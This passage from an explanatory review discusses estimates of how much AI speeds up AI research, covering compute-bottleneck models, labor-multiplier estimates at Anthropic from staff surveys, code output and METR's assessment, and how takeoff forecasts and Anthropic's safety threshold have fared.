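Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10x is implausible and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32x or higher. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labor to equipment varies about twofold, while automating AI research could change it by several orders of magnitude. Their data also cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers could also stop unpromising experiments early or test ideas on smaller models, options with no clear equivalent in a washing machine factory.

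Greenblatt objects to extrapolating the formula without knowing whether labor or computing power is already the bottleneck. He imagines a world with today's chips where the only AI researcher, Bob, thinks ten times slower than a typical employee. Someone there could use the same formula to conclude that unlimited labor would make progress only a few times faster than Bob does, but real AI companies progress far faster than that.

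He also points out that the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people working on leading AI systems has grown perhaps a thousand- or ten-thousand-fold. If labor and chips were poor substitutes, labor should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips.

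Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple formula. But it is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, those using, say, 1% as much computing power as the largest training run, rather than computing power itself. The largest runs have grown at least as fast as companies' total computing power, so a company can run about as many of these experiments as before, or fewer. Davidson also found the Bob example less convincing. In Bob's world, extra chips would be worth almost nothing because Bob couldn't use them, whereas real companies pay a lot for both chips and researchers.

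Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift toward computing power when it gets cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labor can largely replace computing power and there is no ceiling. If it is below 1, there is a ceiling, and at zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more computing power.

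The estimated elasticity was 2.58 with computing power as the input, but −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with near-frontier experiments as the input. The same data therefore suggest that computing power is either not a hard limit or an almost absolute one, depending on which input is used.

The results differ because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computation became much cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that labor's share of their costs fell, as it would if computation and labor were substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their costs on experiments, which suggests that they could not use labor instead.

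Neither estimate is solid. The study has only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate for that version badly wrong. The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently, which would mean there is a ceiling after all.

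A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) called the evidence on computing power mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They said it was unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and that settling this would take more data.

### From full automation to takeoff

Under Greenblatt's formulas, a 3x AI makes overall AI progress only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. This mild start to takeoff fits his expectation that 3x AI will arrive more than a year before very generally superhuman AI.

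He expects a much larger effect from full automation. In an interview recorded in February 2025, he gave a median guess that research would speed up about 20 times and stay that fast for some months or years. His range was very wide, and at his 25th percentile, progress would be barely faster than before.

Greenblatt bases this guess on an estimate of the AI workforce. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he supposes that a company at full automation could run 20,000 AIs, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and 50 times as fast. The AIs are faster because they work around the clock (3x), think faster (5x), coordinate better (2x), and can use more computation on hard steps or hand easy ones to a cheaper model (2x). These factors multiply to 60, which he rounds down to 50 in case he is too optimistic.

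The 50x is the speed of each AI worker, and the 20x is how much faster research goes after the losses from scarce chips and from splitting up the work. Under the square-root rule, a 20x speed-up in software progress requires a labor multiplier of 400. The AIs' speed would supply a factor of 50, so their number and quality would have to supply another factor of eight.

If only software progress speeds up, a 20x speed-up makes AI progress 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 = 8.6 times faster overall. The overall multiplier depends on when this happens. Greenblatt and Lifland expect growth in computing power to slow by around 2030 if AI is not yet very impressive, because of the huge investment required and the limited capacity of chip factories. Software would then make up somewhat more of AI progress, so the same software speed-up would give a higher overall multiplier, but it would apply to a slower normal pace.

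Greenblatt's median estimate is that the first year after full automation would bring about five years' worth of overall AI progress at the normal rate. This is less than 8.6, presumably because improvements get harder to find as the AIs use up the easier ones. He equates this progress to a million-fold increase in effective compute, meaning the old methods would need a million times more computing power to match the new AI. He speculates that this could turn the 20,000 AIs into 20 million, each working 200 times faster than a person and far more capable than any human expert. If so, very generally superhuman AI would follow full automation within about a year. In August 2026, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast similarly summarized Greenblatt's argument as four or five years of progress leading to AI that can do basically any job.

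Other forecasts allow for a fast takeoff. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, estimated about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress within one year. Davidson had earlier given a 10–40% chance of a larger jump, a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year without new hardware. At the normal rate Greenblatt assumes, this would be a little over four years of progress.

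How long a speed-up lasts depends on whether better AI adds to research labor faster than new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a number r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement helps produce the next one sooner, and gradually fades if r is below 1. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9.

They calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else, such as a shortage of compute, held research back, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. At first, software would take four and a half months to double in efficiency, as it does now, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the immediate jump that Greenblatt expects from full automation. In two of the three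 areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, so the data do not rule out progress slowing even with enough compute.

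## Where AI stands on the scale and how the forecasts fared

Estimates of the labor multiplier at Anthropic in 2026 range from about 1.5x in April to about 12x in November. Better models explain some of the difference, but much of it comes from how people made the estimates. Because nobody can observe the multiplier directly, researchers estimate it by asking staff how much AI helps them, counting the code staff produce, or working backward from how fast the company's models improve.

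### What staff report

The 12x figure is what Anthropic's staff informally say they gain from the company's internal models, according to Cotra. The median answer in a March 2026 Anthropic survey was 4x. That survey was a Slack poll of 130 people, and the two before it had fewer than 20 respondents each.

Greenblatt did not believe the 4x figure. In an April post on Redwood Research's blog, he guessed with low confidence that the labor multiplier was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thought employees who had considered the question in detail would also give an answer closer to 1.5x than 4x. Anthropic had not published the question, so staff might have been estimating how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. That number can be far higher than the labor multiplier because people give AI many tasks they would otherwise skip.

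In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x. Speed can increase more than value because, for example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard adds little to the project. The labor multiplier is closer to the gain in value. Most respondents didn't work at leading AI companies, so their answers can't be used to place Anthropic on the scale.

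People may overstate their gains even when a question is well worded. METR examined the seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about METR's trial in early 2025.

In that trial, METR decided at random which tasks 16 open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The slowdown result is out of date, because today's models are far stronger than those of early 2025, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is a good reason to discount self-reports.

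METR has not been able to replace the result with a reliable new one. METR (2026) reported in February that cutting the pay in its repeat trial from $150 to $50 an hour had affected who took part, and that it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more.

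If staff still overstate their gains as much as Greenblatt thought they did in the spring, when they reported 4x and he estimated 1.55x, the corrected multiplier would be between four and five instead of 12. This rough correction is only as reliable as his April guess, but it shows that the 12x figure doesn't establish that Anthropic has a 10x AI.

### What code output implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa used this figure to estimate the labor multiplier.

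Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI speeds up none of their other work. In the simplest version of his model, code and other work matter equally, and the gain is:

labor multiplier = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The exponent is the share of time that went to coding. If research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because the other work would soon take up all of the researchers' time. An eightfold increase means that researchers found, or at least thought they had found, uses for much more code.

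The multiplier hardly changes with how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds up coding. To produce eight times as much code in 17% of their time, they would have to code 23 times faster, for a multiplier of 2.75. If code is a good replacement, they might spend 83% of their time on it and need to code only 4.8 times faster for the same output, for a multiplier of 2.91. Kwa gets a lower range, 2.33 to 2.66, when he assumes that AI helps less with the most important code. His central estimate is about 2.5x.

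The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, a middle value that Kwa himself calls sketchy, the multiplier drops to about 2. People also write code they barely need, because it now takes little effort or because working with AI is fun.

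Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula then gives a multiplier of only 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess from April. Rush agrees that 2x is plausible but objects to changing one's mind so much because of a single metric. A commenter on Kwa's post similarly argued that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they may find good ones only about as often as before.

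The simple model's estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times faster. Code output therefore suggests that Anthropic was near the 3x level by mid-2026, and it gives little support to 10x.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment started from the performance of Anthropic's models rather than the work of its staff. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

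The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, in which case 1.9x is an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

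Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models rule out that reading.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

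Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The redactions also cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful for estimating the labor multiplier. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the question.

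Tadepalli thinks that AI's share is below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but his objection is about the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to give them more compute for the tests, and that extra compute deserves part of the credit.

### What a doubling implies about labor

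Cotra starts her estimate of the multiplier from the doubling in the pace of overall progress. Training compute did not grow faster, so the pace of software progress must have more than doubled, and she estimates that it sped up two to three times. She then assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.

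Cotra raises the estimate to about 10x because ideas get harder to find. A company that progresses twice as fast also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so the extra labor has to come from AI. After several months, the multiplier has to be higher than the one that first doubled the pace. Cotra calls the 10x very uncertain, and she didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts.

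Greenblatt's conversion rules require very different labor speedups for the same doubling. Under his 2024 formula, labor has to be about four to five times faster if the compute bottleneck removes 25% to 39% of the gain. Under the square-root rule, it has to be about 12 times faster. Under his 2026 formula, in which software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, up from two fifths, it has to be 5.3 times faster.

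The table applies these rules to different readings of METR's assessment. It leaves out Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise every figure.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | 2024 formula | Square-root rule | 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (estimate with all developers' models) | 2.3–2.6x | 4x | 2.4x |
| 1.5x (AI caused half of a doubling) | 2.7–3.0x | 5.1x | 2.8x |
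| 1.8x (AI caused 80% of a doubling) | 3.7–4.3x | 9x | 4.2x |
| 2x (AI caused all of a doubling) | 4.3–5.1x | 12.3x | 5.3x |

Greenblatt isn't sure of the constants in his newer formula either. He considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labor is 0.7 or 0.3 instead of 0.55, in which case a doubling would require 3.7x or 21x labor. As he understands it, the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8x. Anthropic wrote in the spring that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain its staff were reporting, or about 40x. Greenblatt found this very hard to believe.

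Anthropic has therefore probably passed the 3x level. Whether it has a 10x AI depends on the conversion. If the square-root rule holds and AI caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic is at or near 10x. Under either of Greenblatt's other formulas, it is about halfway to 10x.

Other companies may be at different points. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organizational investment.

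A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. Both statements can be true if AI's help made up for ideas getting harder to find, which would keep progress steady while the labor multiplier rose. Google DeepMind may also be getting less out of AI than Anthropic is.

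### How the forecasts fared

In January 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance that an AI company would have a 10x AI in use by January 2027. He would have said 25% if the forecast had allowed some time for staff to adopt the AI. With a month left, the outcome also depends on the conversion. The forecast has come true at Anthropic if Cotra is right, but it will probably fail if the multiplier is four or five. Even a multiplier of four or five would be hard to reconcile with the view of Greenblatt's critic that AI short of AGI would at most double the speed of research. Under Greenblatt's formulas, software research must run at least 2.5 times faster to double the speed of overall progress.

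Greenblatt's later forecasts were too cautious. In August 2025, he lowered his chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because AI had improved less that year than he had thought it might. He expected the pace to stay roughly the same for the next year or two. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which he extrapolated to be about four years away. METR reported its doubling 15 months later.

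By spring 2026 he had reversed the change. Writing for Redwood Research, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, mainly because AI had become much better at large software tasks whose results are easy to check. He still expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports. Under Greenblatt's 2026 formula, that corresponds to a labor multiplier between 1.4 and 2.

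The AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts in November. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. Before the revision, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is the estimated speed-up at Anthropic, so the new forecasts don't independently confirm that estimate.

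Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would be able to do four-hour tasks, but he seems to have overestimated how much an AI with that ability would speed up research. In March 2026, he estimated that AI had a 50% chance of completing easily checked software tasks that take a person between one month and several years. He put this at around 20 times the equivalent length for METR's more varied tasks. Even one month, or about 160 working hours, would imply about eight hours on METR's tasks, yet his estimate of the labor multiplier in April was only 1.55x.

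The comparison is loose because METR's measure, with its particular tasks and 50% success rate, is easier to meet than t-AGI. The tasks a model can complete are much shorter if it has to be more reliable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR result in which the best model of the time reached 80% success only on tasks of about 70 minutes. Greenblatt also thinks the task length is two or three times shorter for typical work inside AI companies than for METR's tasks. The AI of early 2026 was therefore probably not a four-hour AGI, and his original guess may still be roughly right.

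### Anthropic's safety threshold

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of overall AI progress, the kind of measure Greenblatt had rejected for defining capability levels. In early November, the company wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it might soon meet the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had. The policy counts both observed and expected progress. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

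In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the line, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

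A threshold for overall progress lets a company avoid the uncertain conversion to labor, but research can become much faster before AI's contribution reaches the threshold. Kwa imagines that over two years AI makes researchers 3.5 times faster while the computing power for their experiments grows eightfold. Under Greenblatt's exponents, the faster labor doubles the speed of research, and the extra computing power multiplies it by another 2.5. Research would then run about five times as fast as before, but AI's contribution would only just have reached 2x.
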